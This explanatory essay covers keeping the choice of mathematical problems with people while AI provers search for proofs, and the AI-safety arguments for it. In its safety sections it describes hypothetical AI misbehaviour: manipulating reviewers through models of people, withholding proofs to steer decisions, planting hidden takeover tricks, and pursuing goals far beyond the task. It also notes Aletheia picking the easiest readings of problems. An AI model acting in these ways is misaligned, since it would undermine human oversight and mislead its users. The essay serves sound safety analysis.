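# Keeping the choice of mathematical problems with people while AI searches for proofs

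## Conjectures, proofs and who picks the problem

Human problem selection is a proposed way of using AI in mathematics. People decide which questions to pursue, and an AI system, called a "prover", only searches for proofs of given statements or counterexamples to them. The decisions left to people can be of any size, from choosing a whole research programme to choosing a single statement. The proposal comes from writing on AI safety, where its appeal is that an AI working only on proofs has little occasion to deal with people or pursue its own goals. Many mathematicians want something similar, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

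### Two claims about even numbers

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody suspects is true but nobody has yet proved. In 1742 Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed in letters the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself). The claim holds for 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Euler was sure it was true, but he could not prove it. Checking more cases could not prove it either, because there are infinitely many even numbers, but a single even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would disprove it.

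A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

A formal statement puts a claim into a language that a computer can check. In Lean, one such language, the easier claim and its proof look like this:

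```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there is". The first three lines state that if m is twice some a and n is twice some b, then m + n is twice some c. The last three lines prove this by taking c to be a + b and using a built-in routine called omega for the arithmetic.

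A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. A small central program, the kernel, does the checking, and its result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. The introductory slides *Lean* use the example of proving that 3 is odd. The proof must supply a number k with 3 = 2k + 1, so the kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

All this checking concerns the proof, so it does not catch a misstatement, which is a statement given to the prover that differs from the question the mathematician meant. Suppose a mathematician writes Goldbach's claim in Lean and forgets the words "greater than 2". The number 2 is then a counterexample. A prover will find it at once and the kernel will rightly certify it, but nobody will have learned anything about Goldbach's question. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*,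 describe the same slip with Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version lets the numbers be zero, a machine can produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something famous, adds the cruder case of a complicated formula that somebody has just named "TheRiemannHypothesis".

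Finding proofs and checking them began as separate projects. The chapter on theorem proving in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) traces the first to programs that started from known facts and applied rules of inference to try to reach the theorem. There were astronomically many possible paths, and almost all of them led nowhere. The builders of proof assistants took on the more modest task of checking proofs and left the ideas to people. Many current provers combine the two, with a language model proposing steps and a proof assistant checking them. Others write proofs in ordinary English, which a human or another AI system then has to check.

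### How the arrangement works

A person supplies the question. The prover returns a proof, a counterexample or nothing, and a person decides what comes next. If it returns nothing, the person learns little, because the statement may be true, false or too hard for that prover.

A project at Carnegie Mellon University comes close to this pattern. In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) took up a question about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some pairs. For chosen sizes s and t, the graph must contain no set of s dots that are all joined to one another and no set of t dots with no lines among them. Such a graph is doubly saturated if adding or removing any one line would create one of these forbidden sets. In 1980 Albertson and Berman asked whether any such graph exists besides the pentagon. Grinstead and Roberts found three more and asked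 in 1982 whether there were others, but the question then received little attention.

The Carnegie Mellon group collected nine small examples by computer and asked ChatGPT for a general pattern, steering it away from approaches they thought fruitless. ChatGPT found a rule that fitted all nine but did not prove it. A later version proved it for s = 4 and every t from 4 upwards, so there are infinitely many of these graphs. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then wrote more than 1,000 lines of Lean that verify the result. The group's own follow-up conjecture is that such graphs exist for nearly every choice of s and t.

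People chose the question, but ChatGPT's output determined much of what followed, including the form in which to compare the nine examples and the general rule that then needed proof. Subgoal choice is the prover's own selection of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one), variants and intermediate questions on the way to the stated goal. Any strong prover must make such choices, so a person who picks the problem does not pick everything the machine will work on.

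People can also have very little role in choosing problems. In a list sweep, somebody runs a prover over a whole catalogue of open problems and keeps what it solves. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions a Google DeepMind study in which the research agent Aletheia worked through 700 of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four open ones on its own. People picked the catalogue, but which four problems were solved depended on what Aletheia could do.

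A prover built on a general language model also doesn't always keep to the three permitted outcomes. Anthropic described a run in which a person asked its model Claude to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers. Claude failed, but it returned a different result as a byproduct and offered to write it up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result. Nobody had selected that problem, unless a request for one theorem also covers other results found along the way.

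### Strategic inertness

The safety case for the arrangement needs more than a human at the start and the end. It needs the prover to be a certain kind of system in between. A system is strategically inert if it meets three conditions:

1. It does its task without modelling people or its own situation. It needs no human model, meaning anything inside the system that represents what people believe, want or will approve, and no self-model, such as a representation of whether it is under test.
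2. It does not aim its outputs at influencing anyone.
3. It pursues no ends beyond the run, that is, beyond the one search that somebody started.

A SAT solver, one of the tools the Carnegie Mellon group used, clearly meets all three. It searches for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no constraints and contains nothing about people. Language models are harder to judge. Proving a theorem about graphs doesn't require a model of people, but a system that learned from human writing may have one anyway.

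One small piece of evidence for this comes from mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. They found that it seemed to do better when they encouraged it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine for its article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that they did not know why. It would be very odd for a SAT solver to respond to encouragement, but responding to it is still far from planning around people.

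Klowden and Tao note that developers design language models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof. Such text can be convincing and still be wrong, so a referee who relies on the look of an argument can be misled, even though this design does not amount to an attempt to manipulate them.

Of the three conditions, the one about goals beyond the run has the oldest illustration. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* cites an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. A person chose the problem in that story, but the damage came from how far the machine went in pursuing it, so human problem selection would not have prevented the damage without some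 limit on the search as well. Working on mathematics does not guarantee any of the three conditions, and later sections test each of them.

### Two motives for keeping the choice human

One reason to keep the choice of problems with people is safety. It limits what a capable AI system can decide, and whom it can affect, in case its aims turn out to be bad or its developers have misjudged it. Another is concern for the health of mathematics, including whether people still understand the subject, who gets credit for results, and whether mathematicians set their own agenda.

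Most mathematicians who defend human choice argue from the disciplinary motive. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) argues that the core of research is recognising which questions matter, an ability usually called mathematical taste. He expects judgments about what is deep or interesting to remain human, because they rest on experience and the shared culture of the field. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medal winner, told Quanta Magazine that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values govern the choice among them. In the same article, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, worried about credit. A version of Google's Gemini had written a proof for a simple case, which gave him and his colleagues the idea for the general one, and he could not say whose idea it was.

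Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, worries that the mathematical literature could grow enormously within a decade or two without any human community really understanding it, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He wrote this in a post on the Leiden Declaration, a statement of standards for AI in mathematics with more than 3,000 signatories. Some colleagues go further. Liu mentions M. Weinreich's August 2026 case for total opposition to AI in mathematics and an Association for Human Mathematics that dates from September.

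Klowden and Tao come closer than these writers to joining the two motives. They mention a possible threat to the whole species, but their remedy is to ask who benefits from each use of AI and who bears the burden. Within mathematics itself, they worry mainly about a large number of papers that are correct and new but don't help anyone understand anything.

The two motives can lead to different designs. A sealed prover that has no contact with anyone and returns a million lines of checked code may serve the safety motive very well, but it does nothing for understanding. A conversational assistant that knows its user's habits and explains every step may be excellent for understanding, but it also has a detailed model of the person who picks the next problem and constant opportunities to influence them. So a leading mathematician's wish for people to keep choosing the problems is poor evidence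 that this makes anyone safer.

### Where AI mathematics stands in late 2026

In 2000 Gowers forecast something like the present division of labour, a golden age in which computers would do the dull parts of research and leave people free for deeper ideas. He expected it to be short because he thought that within the century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to completely transform the practice of pure mathematics. In April 2026 Przybocki and colleagues wrote that the golden age was beginning. Gowers has since reported that a GPT-5.6 model twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

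AI provers have improved so quickly since 2025 that most older judgments of what they can do are useless. In July 2025 the best models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and the two strongest entries that Liu lists solved five or six each. As late as April, Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI systems were like jumping robots, able to clear a wall that a person could not climb but nowhere near the Everests of the subject.

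OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture followed in May. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. He found it with Claude, and others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof,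 so the volunteers did not need to read the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge chose the problem and pointed the work towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that Alpöge says went beyond his command of some of the mathematics (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The same article cites Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof.

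Some of the autumn's other announcements are less solid. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which nobody had independently checked when Liu wrote. In October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another million-dollar prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize expressly rules out the weak kind of existence proof the company had produced.

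## What safety human problem choice is meant to provide

The idea that an AI might be safe if it only proved theorems predates today's AI theorem provers. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested it in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI far more capable than people. He uses "oracle" to mean an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

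### A machine that only proves predetermined theorems

Alice first assumes that an oracle must be safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob replies that it is only as safe as its builders' ability to make answering questions its only goal. So Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation. Bob says that the AI can still manipulate the people who read its answers, and that even if nobody tells it about people, it may learn a lot from its own code. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive, since a delay can also carry a message. She would ask the AI which of two policies is better for the world. Bob objects that a hostile AI could choose its answer to help some future hostile AI.

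Alice's last design contains no questions about the world. People choose the theorems in advance. The AI writes proofs in ZF, a verifier reads them and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

Bob counts an AI as useful only if it could be "pivotal", for instance by protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. Alice says that her machine could settle the Riemann Hypothesis and take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that it would put some fields decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead, because most of MIRI's work lies in thinking up the theorems. A reader who simply wants more mathematics has no reason to accept Bob's standard and would find the machine very useful.

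Alice then asks whether the machine could also suggest theorems, for example by showing people the outline of a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors with the same goals. Bob worries that the machine will include a hidden trick that later lets it take over. It would have "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the design of future AI. Checking the proofs would not remove this worry, because every theorem about the suggested design could be true and the design could still have a dangerous property that no theorem covered.

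Bob's example comes from AI design, where a bad suggestion could do enormous harm. A machine that suggested theorems about graphs would mostly influence how some mathematicians spend their time. So the danger of letting a machine choose problems depends heavily on the subject, a point the dialogue doesn't discuss.

Human problem selection is only one of the limits that Alice's final design places on the machine. People choose the theorem, a mechanical checker judges the proof, and people see only the verdict, which is 1 if the proof passes. The choice of theorem determines what a 1 means, and the checker ensures that even a hostile machine cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. The machine can still withhold a proof it has found. A comment under Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, the same dialogue on an explanatory website, points out that an AI that sometimes declines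 to answer can cause trouble. For example, if a company asks for security proofs of two encryption schemes and plans to adopt whichever one gets a proof, a machine that finds both proofs can make the company's decision by returning only one.

The one-bit limit may also be weaker than it looks. Another comment there says the machine is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. If such a solver always does its best, people can ask whether a solution exists that starts with 1, then whether one exists that starts with 1 followed by 0, and so on until they have the whole solution. Mathematicians would want to do this because they usually want the proof, not only to know that one exists. Real arrangements in mathematics therefore tend to keep the human choice and the checker but drop the one-bit limit, and Bob's concession doesn't cover them. The volunteers' check of the Riemann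 proof came fairly close to Alice's machine, but anyone can study the whole proof.

### Why a pure prover might be easier to build

Yudkowsky returned to provers in 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects his main remarks. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would turn to that plan at once, because a superhuman prover that was not "agentic" seemed much easier to build than the alternatives. By "agentic" he meant roughly "pursuing goals", in the everyday sense.

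Yudkowsky sketched how one might build such a system. Suppose the target is the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers with a + b = c, and its proof lies only slightly beyond human reach. A "shallow mind" could perhaps find the proof by searching very deeply and memorising a vast number of simple patterns, which it would learn by setting itself problems and solving them. It would not have to grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do. An outer program would direct the search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought this program might be powerful enough without reasoning about itself. The system would then have no self-model, which is part of the definition of strategic inertness.

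Yudkowsky attached important caveats to this hope. Human mathematics is full of goals, he said, because people prove subtheorems on the way to theorems, and a machine would also need something to supply that direction. He also suspected that Ngo saw mathematical ability as more separate from other abilities than it is. People prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use for making handaxes and dealing with one another. If we understood that equipment better, he argued, we would find it more plausible that a strong prover could generalise to manipulating humans. He claimed only that his understanding of intelligence did not rule out building such a prover without killing everybody, not that he knew how to do it.

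Having a goal within a search is different from having one beyond it. A chess program has a goal in the sense that it looks for moves that lead to checkmate, but it has no plans for what happens after the game. A prover that looks for a lemma to finish a proof can be just as harmless. Yudkowsky worries that training a system to get through very long and difficult searches may give it a general skill at reaching goals, and nothing guarantees that this skill will apply only to theorems.

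People in the same debates disagreed about how close a good prover is to a dangerous machine. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky comments that he is "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", and he puts designing nanomachinery in a different class of problem. A participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* regarded actually good theorem proving as "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (an AI with general abilities like those of people).

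Claude has proved the Riemann Hypothesis without causing a catastrophe, but this does little to support the hope that a shallow mind could do such mathematics. Claude is a general language model that can also hold conversations and write software, so its success fits the view that great mathematical ability comes with general ability at least as well as it fits the view that the two can be separated. A narrow prover of the kind Yudkowsky described might have managed the same proof, but nobody has shown that it could.

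### Why choosing problems seems to need a model of people

The kernel can check a prover's proofs without human input, but no similar test exists for whether a theorem was worth proving. The axioms of ZF have infinitely many consequences, and most of them, like 4,817 + 2,906 = 7,723, are uninteresting. A system that chooses among them needs information about which are valuable, and the obvious source is what mathematicians publish, cite, praise and ignore. To use this information, the system must predict what mathematicians will value, so it must have a human model.

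Venkatesh's and Moradifam's views on human values and mathematical taste both imply that a machine with good taste would have learned a lot about mathematicians.

A developer might try to let an AI choose problems without a model of humans by giving it a formal score for interest. One candidate compares the length of a statement with the length of its shortest known proof, on the theory that a short statement with a long proof is deep. A statement that gives the millionth decimal digit of π scores very well, but mathematicians have no use for it. Another candidate counts how often other proofs use a result. This is more sensible, but any library of existing proofs consists of things that people chose to prove, so the score still reflects their preferences. It is therefore plausible that an AI that chooses problems will have a model of humans, but this would no longer follow if someone found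 a good formal definition of interesting mathematics.

The separation also doesn't keep all information about people from the prover. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, observe that even highly abstract tasks such as puzzle solving contain information about whoever designed the puzzles. Someone who submits forty statements about one encryption scheme reveals something about their interests. This is little information compared with a training set full of human writing, but a prover given human-chosen problems receives some evidence about people however carefully its developers trained it.

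### Independent audits

A system that predicts what people value is often judged by those same people, which makes their approval weaker evidence that its work is good. Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on data from fake cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI has information about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it can also predict what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to those predictions, and making a bad design look good may be easier than making a good one.

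Suppose two systems each propose 100 research directions, of which 30 are fruitful, and a panel of experts approves 27 of the 30 fruitful ones from each system. The first system has learned only mathematics, and the panel also approves 7 of its 70 poor proposals. Approval is then strong evidence that a proposal is fruitful, because 27 of the 34 approved proposals, or 79 per cent, are. The second system has also learned what panels like, and the panel approves 63 of its 70 poor proposals. Only 27 of its 90 approved proposals, or 30 per cent, are fruitful, which is the same share as among all 100, so the panel's approval provides no evidence that a proposal is fruitful.

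Kumar and Garrabrant express this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgment meant to test them, which makes the test less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers. The student's mark goes up but becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

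The audit argument applies more strongly to some parts of mathematics than to others. A proof checker's kernel uses no human judgment, so knowing what people like doesn't help a system get a false proof past it. That knowledge helps only where a person is the judge, as with an informal proof, an explanation, or the question of what to work on next. No kernel can check a choice of problem, so human judgment is the only check on a machine's proposals, and that check is weaker when the machine has a model of what people like. This is probably the best safety reason for keeping the choice with people.

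Leaving out human models does not completely solve the problem. If developers reject a flawed output, modify the system and try again, they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice, even if none of the systems models people. A laboratory would do this if it tried twenty provers and kept the one whose suggestions its mathematicians liked best. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a human model directly.

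Kumar and Garrabrant have other reasons for caution about human models, mostly to do with accidents. If a bug turns a limited task into an unlimited pursuit of some objective, an objective about puzzles seems less dangerous than one about people, particularly if the bug reverses the objective's sign. A system with a good psychological model of people can also hide its activity from them, or find gaps in their security, much more easily. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think that, among possible designs, a system that models humans accurately is very close to one that manipulates them.

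They do not regard all this as decisive. It isn't obvious how to put a system without a human model to good use. For example, they ask how we would use a complete solution to theorem proving to bring about a better future. Human models may also improve performance, so a developer who avoids them could fall behind. They advise deciding early whether to use human models, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all.

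*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a later conversation about the same question between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The main counterargument in it is that a developer who wants to keep human models out of a system has to give up supervising how it thinks, because a system supervised that way will learn about people in order to satisfy them. That supervision might have made the system a good deal safer. The loss is smaller for a prover than for an AI that designs transit systems, because a prover can get feedback on correctness from a proof assistant. But a proof assistant checks the finished proof and doesn't show what the prover was doing while it searched.

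### Training on science alone

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a training plan, called STEM AI, based on the case against human models. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network computes, to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything else. Without complex models of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick people.

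Hubinger still thought that if training produced the best possible solver of STEM problems, it would probably be malign, because a wide range of goals would give it reasons to come into conflict with humans. He hoped that a real model would never reach that point if it considered only the problems in its sandbox. But such a model could create other models, and those might consider things outside the sandbox.

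Hubinger saw two possible remedies. One is to prevent the trained model from optimising, that is, from searching for the best way to reach an objective. A prover can hardly work without searching, so its developers would have to put the search into ordinary code outside the model, much as in Yudkowsky's sketch. The other is to allow optimisation but make it myopic, so that the model optimises its output against a fixed standard and ignores what the output leads to later. A myopic prover would meet the condition of having no ends beyond the run. He hoped that either property would be easier to enforce if the system did not model humans, partly because modelling an agent such as a human might make a model more agent-like itself.

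Hubinger thought that STEM AI might bring very large economic benefits, for instance through work on protein folding. His main objection was that it can't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, because that work requires thinking about humans and STEM AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about them. The technology it produced could make powerful AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. He mentioned whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a brain on a computer, as a STEM project that might help with alignment, but he was unsure.

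His objection is too broad when applied to a prover. Some alignment research is mathematics that never mentions people, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. A proof that a kernel can check is about the clearest case of this. The paper describes alignment research that resembles philosophy as much harder to evaluate, and the human record there is also worse. A prover would be of little use for that research, and somebody has to do much of it before there is anything to prove. For example, a proof that an AI is safe requires a definition of "safe", and nobody has a satisfactory one.

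Human problem selection restricts what people let a system decide, which makes it different from STEM AI, a restriction on what the system learns. The two are easy to confuse, but a system can meet either restriction without meeting the other. For example, a program that generates formal statements at random and tries to prove them picks its own problems but has no model of people. Conversely, a chatbot that gets every problem from a professor may have learned a great deal about professors.

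### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers sets out the full case for human problem selection. Combining their arguments gives a case that needs roughly the following premises, each with its topic in brackets.

1. People can pick mathematical problems that are worth solving and safe to solve. (Choice of problem)
2. A machine that picked problems well would have to predict what mathematicians value. (Choice of problem)
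3. A machine that makes such predictions can mislead people more easily, above all when those people also judge its proposals. (Choice of problem)
4. Training can produce a strong prover without giving it a human model or general skill at pursuing goals. (Training)
5. The training of the prover actually in use did produce a system like that. (Training)
6. The prover works only on the statement it receives, and a mechanical checker judges the result. (How people run it)

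If all six are true, the prover is close to strategically inert, and its users have kept for themselves the decision in which a machine could most easily influence them. The premises about choice are fairly well supported, except the premise that people will pick problems that are safe to solve. That depends on the people, and human problem choice protects only against a machine's bad choices. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a prover to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography and to find zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The proposal is for an organisation that would use these abilities to stop dangerous AI research, but a criminal could submit the same statements.

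The premises about training are weaker. Training might be able to produce a strong and narrow prover, and Yudkowsky's sketch is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But many of the provers now in use are not narrow, because their developers started from general language models. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI to be much less likely to form models of humans if it learned in computer-generated environments than if it learned from human text and video. Claude and ChatGPT learned from enormous amounts of human text.

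Keeping the choice of problem with people removes one occasion for a model like this to use its human model, but not its ability to do so. Suppose a mathematician gives the model a question about graphs and forbids it to suggest a follow-up. It can no longer steer the mathematician's next project by recommending one, but it can still influence that project through the lemmas it presents, how promising it makes a failed attempt sound, and the comments it writes around a formal proof. Claude's failed Riemann run produced a byproduct that influenced what people looked at next, even though a person had picked the problem.

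Leaving the choice of problems to people still has some value. If a model did have bad aims, it would have one less way to act on them, and people have no mechanical way to check this choice. Training may also benefit indirectly. A developer who wants a model to suggest good problems will be tempted to train it on mathematicians' reactions to its suggestions, which would teach the model more about what mathematicians approve of. A developer who leaves the suggestions to people doesn't need that data.

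A general model that hands proofs to a narrow prover may not be as safe as the prover is alone. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish a superintelligent oracle, which might manipulate its user, from a domain-specific one, a component that a larger AI system consults about a subject such as algebra. Flaws in the component aren't dangerous in themselves while people use it only for its own subject, but they can be when it is part of a system with more general abilities. The larger system might exploit them to give answers that are hard to verify, and so carry out plans that its user doesn't notice.

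The flaws Sarma and Hay have in mind are ordinary ones, such as computer algebra programs sometimes simplifying an expression before checking where it is defined. Such a program simplifies (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0 and answers x = 1, where the original fraction is 0/0. Sarma and Hay recommend combining these programs with theorem provers, and the most trustworthy version they describe puts the algebra inside a proof assistant that proves every simplification correct. This would leave a larger system that uses the program with fewer errors to exploit. They also list controls for the larger system, such as resetting it after each question so that it can't manipulate its user over many conversations. Those controls would still be needed with a sound algebra program, because the general model still writes the program's questions and explains its answers.

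## Deciding which choices stay with people

"Humans choose the problem" can describe very different arrangements. One mathematician might ask an AI prover to find something new about prime numbers, choosing little more than the subject. Another might write a formal statement and approve every lemma. Anyone setting up such an arrangement has to decide which choices people will keep.

### Five levels of choice

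The table lists the choices from largest to smallest, with examples about even numbers and primes.

| Level | Example | What a person must do to hold it | What the machine could influence if it held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | Study sums of primes | Decide which family of questions to work on and for how long | Which parts of mathematics advance |
| Problem | Goldbach's conjecture | Pick the question and decide when to give up on it | Where people's time and computing power go |
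| Exact statement | Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | Write or check every definition and condition | What a certified proof means |
| Subgoals | Prove it first for all sufficiently large even numbers | Approve each lemma or variant before the machine works on it | Which partial results and follow-up questions people see |
| Single proof steps | Rewrite 2a + 2b as 2(a + b) | Make or approve each inference | Very little, if a kernel checks the proof |

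A person holds a level if the machine cannot settle the choice at that level without them, whether they make the choice themselves or approve the machine's draft. Approval gives less protection if the machine has a human model, for the reason Kumar and Garrabrant give about audits.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes what a machine would need to do to hold the top level. The machine would propose new theorems and definitions, select a few as interesting, give reasons, and produce a research programme. It would then add its discoveries to what it knows and start again. Such a machine could change the direction of a subject without proving anything false. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that it could rank theorems by how much each one shortens the existing body of proofs. Like the other formal scores for interest, this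 ranking would still reflect human preferences if the proofs came from a human library.

People can choose a problem and still not control which version of it the AI answers. This happened when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of its answers. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to interpret it in the way that was easiest to answer.

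Subgoals are the hardest level for people to control, because a strong prover chooses a huge number of them. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system displays the proof as a flowchart, and the mathematician can point at any step and give directions. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools, do the rest. This lets a person intervene at the two lowest levels without making every decision.

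Frequent intervention reduces safety, because the machine learns about the person from each conversation. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) includes a plan to improve a proving agent using signals from its work with mathematicians. That might make the agent a better partner, but it would also improve its model of people. Someone whose main concern is safety should therefore probably keep firm control of the top three levels and leave most subgoals and proof steps to the machine, with a proof assistant to check the result.

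### Patterns from the machine, conjectures from people

One early use of machine learning in pure mathematics left nearly every choice with people. Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (*Nature*, 2021). Mathematicians started with two properties of the same objects that they suspected were related. The team trained a neural network to predict one from the other. If the network predicted well on new examples, a relation probably existed. The team then used attribution methods, which measure how much each input affects a prediction, to find which inputs mattered most. The mathematicians used this to guess an exact relation and tried to prove it.

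The method led to a theorem connecting algebraic and geometric properties of knots, and to a new conjecture about symmetric groups, which describe the ways to rearrange a set of objects. According to Nature Asia's press summary, once the algorithms have found patterns "the mathematicians take over". People proposed the questions, revised them after seeing the patterns, and decided when to stop looking for patterns and start working on a proof.

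The network influenced where the mathematicians looked, but it could do little to steer them. According to *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review of the work, more traditional statistics could have produced the insight about knots, though not the one about symmetric groups. In a similar case from string theory, mentioned in *AI for Mathematics* (2026), researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a new conjecture that people then proved. A tool like this has no model of the people who use it, so it is close to strategically inert even though it helps them form conjectures.

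### Questions that the machine helps to write

Mathematicians can talk to newer systems about what to prove. In May 2026 Google DeepMind presented a workspace in which a team of Gemini agents carries out a mathematical project. The user mostly talks to one of them, the project coordinator. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) lists "iterative refinement of intent" among the workspace's design principles, because mathematicians often don't know exactly what they want to ask at the start.

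The main example is a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. The user uploads a paper and asks for upper bounds on the variants it discusses. The coordinator replies that the classic version is already solved and that two variants are open. It asks which one the user wants, and whether the aim is to show that a known bound is the best possible or to find any new bound. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals. The user changes some of the wording and approves both before the work begins.

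In this example, the user chose the general problem, but the machine wrote the exact question. The approval step lets a careful user reject a bad draft, but it doesn't help much when the draft leaves out a good question, because the user may never think of it.

The system can also change the question later. Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to use it, gave it an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. The problem asks whether every finite group has a finite presentation (a list of generators and the relations they satisfy) in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system started one attempt to prove this and another to disprove it. One agent found two presentations without the property. These did not settle the question, so it planned to finish with a sharper conjecture instead. An agent reviewing its report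 then found a way to prove the original statement, and the first agent switched to that. The resulting proof had a gap, which Lackenby knew how to fill. He also generalised the result and decided when the paper was finished.

Another user, Gergely Bérczi, supplied conjectures about the coefficients in an expansion. An agent found that one of them was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n. It revised the conjecture and produced a proof, which people were still checking in detail when Zheng and colleagues wrote. The correction was sensible, and a human assistant would probably have made it too. But because the agent had changed the statement, Bérczi had to notice the change to know what the proof was about.

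Semon Rezchikov discussed a technical question with the coordinator until they agreed on a precise version. He later dropped a different approach after the system helped him reach a dead end quickly. He said he could have spent a week on it, "but instead I just moved on". Rezchikov decided to stop, but he based that decision partly on the system's failure, so a system that withheld results could influence a decision like this.

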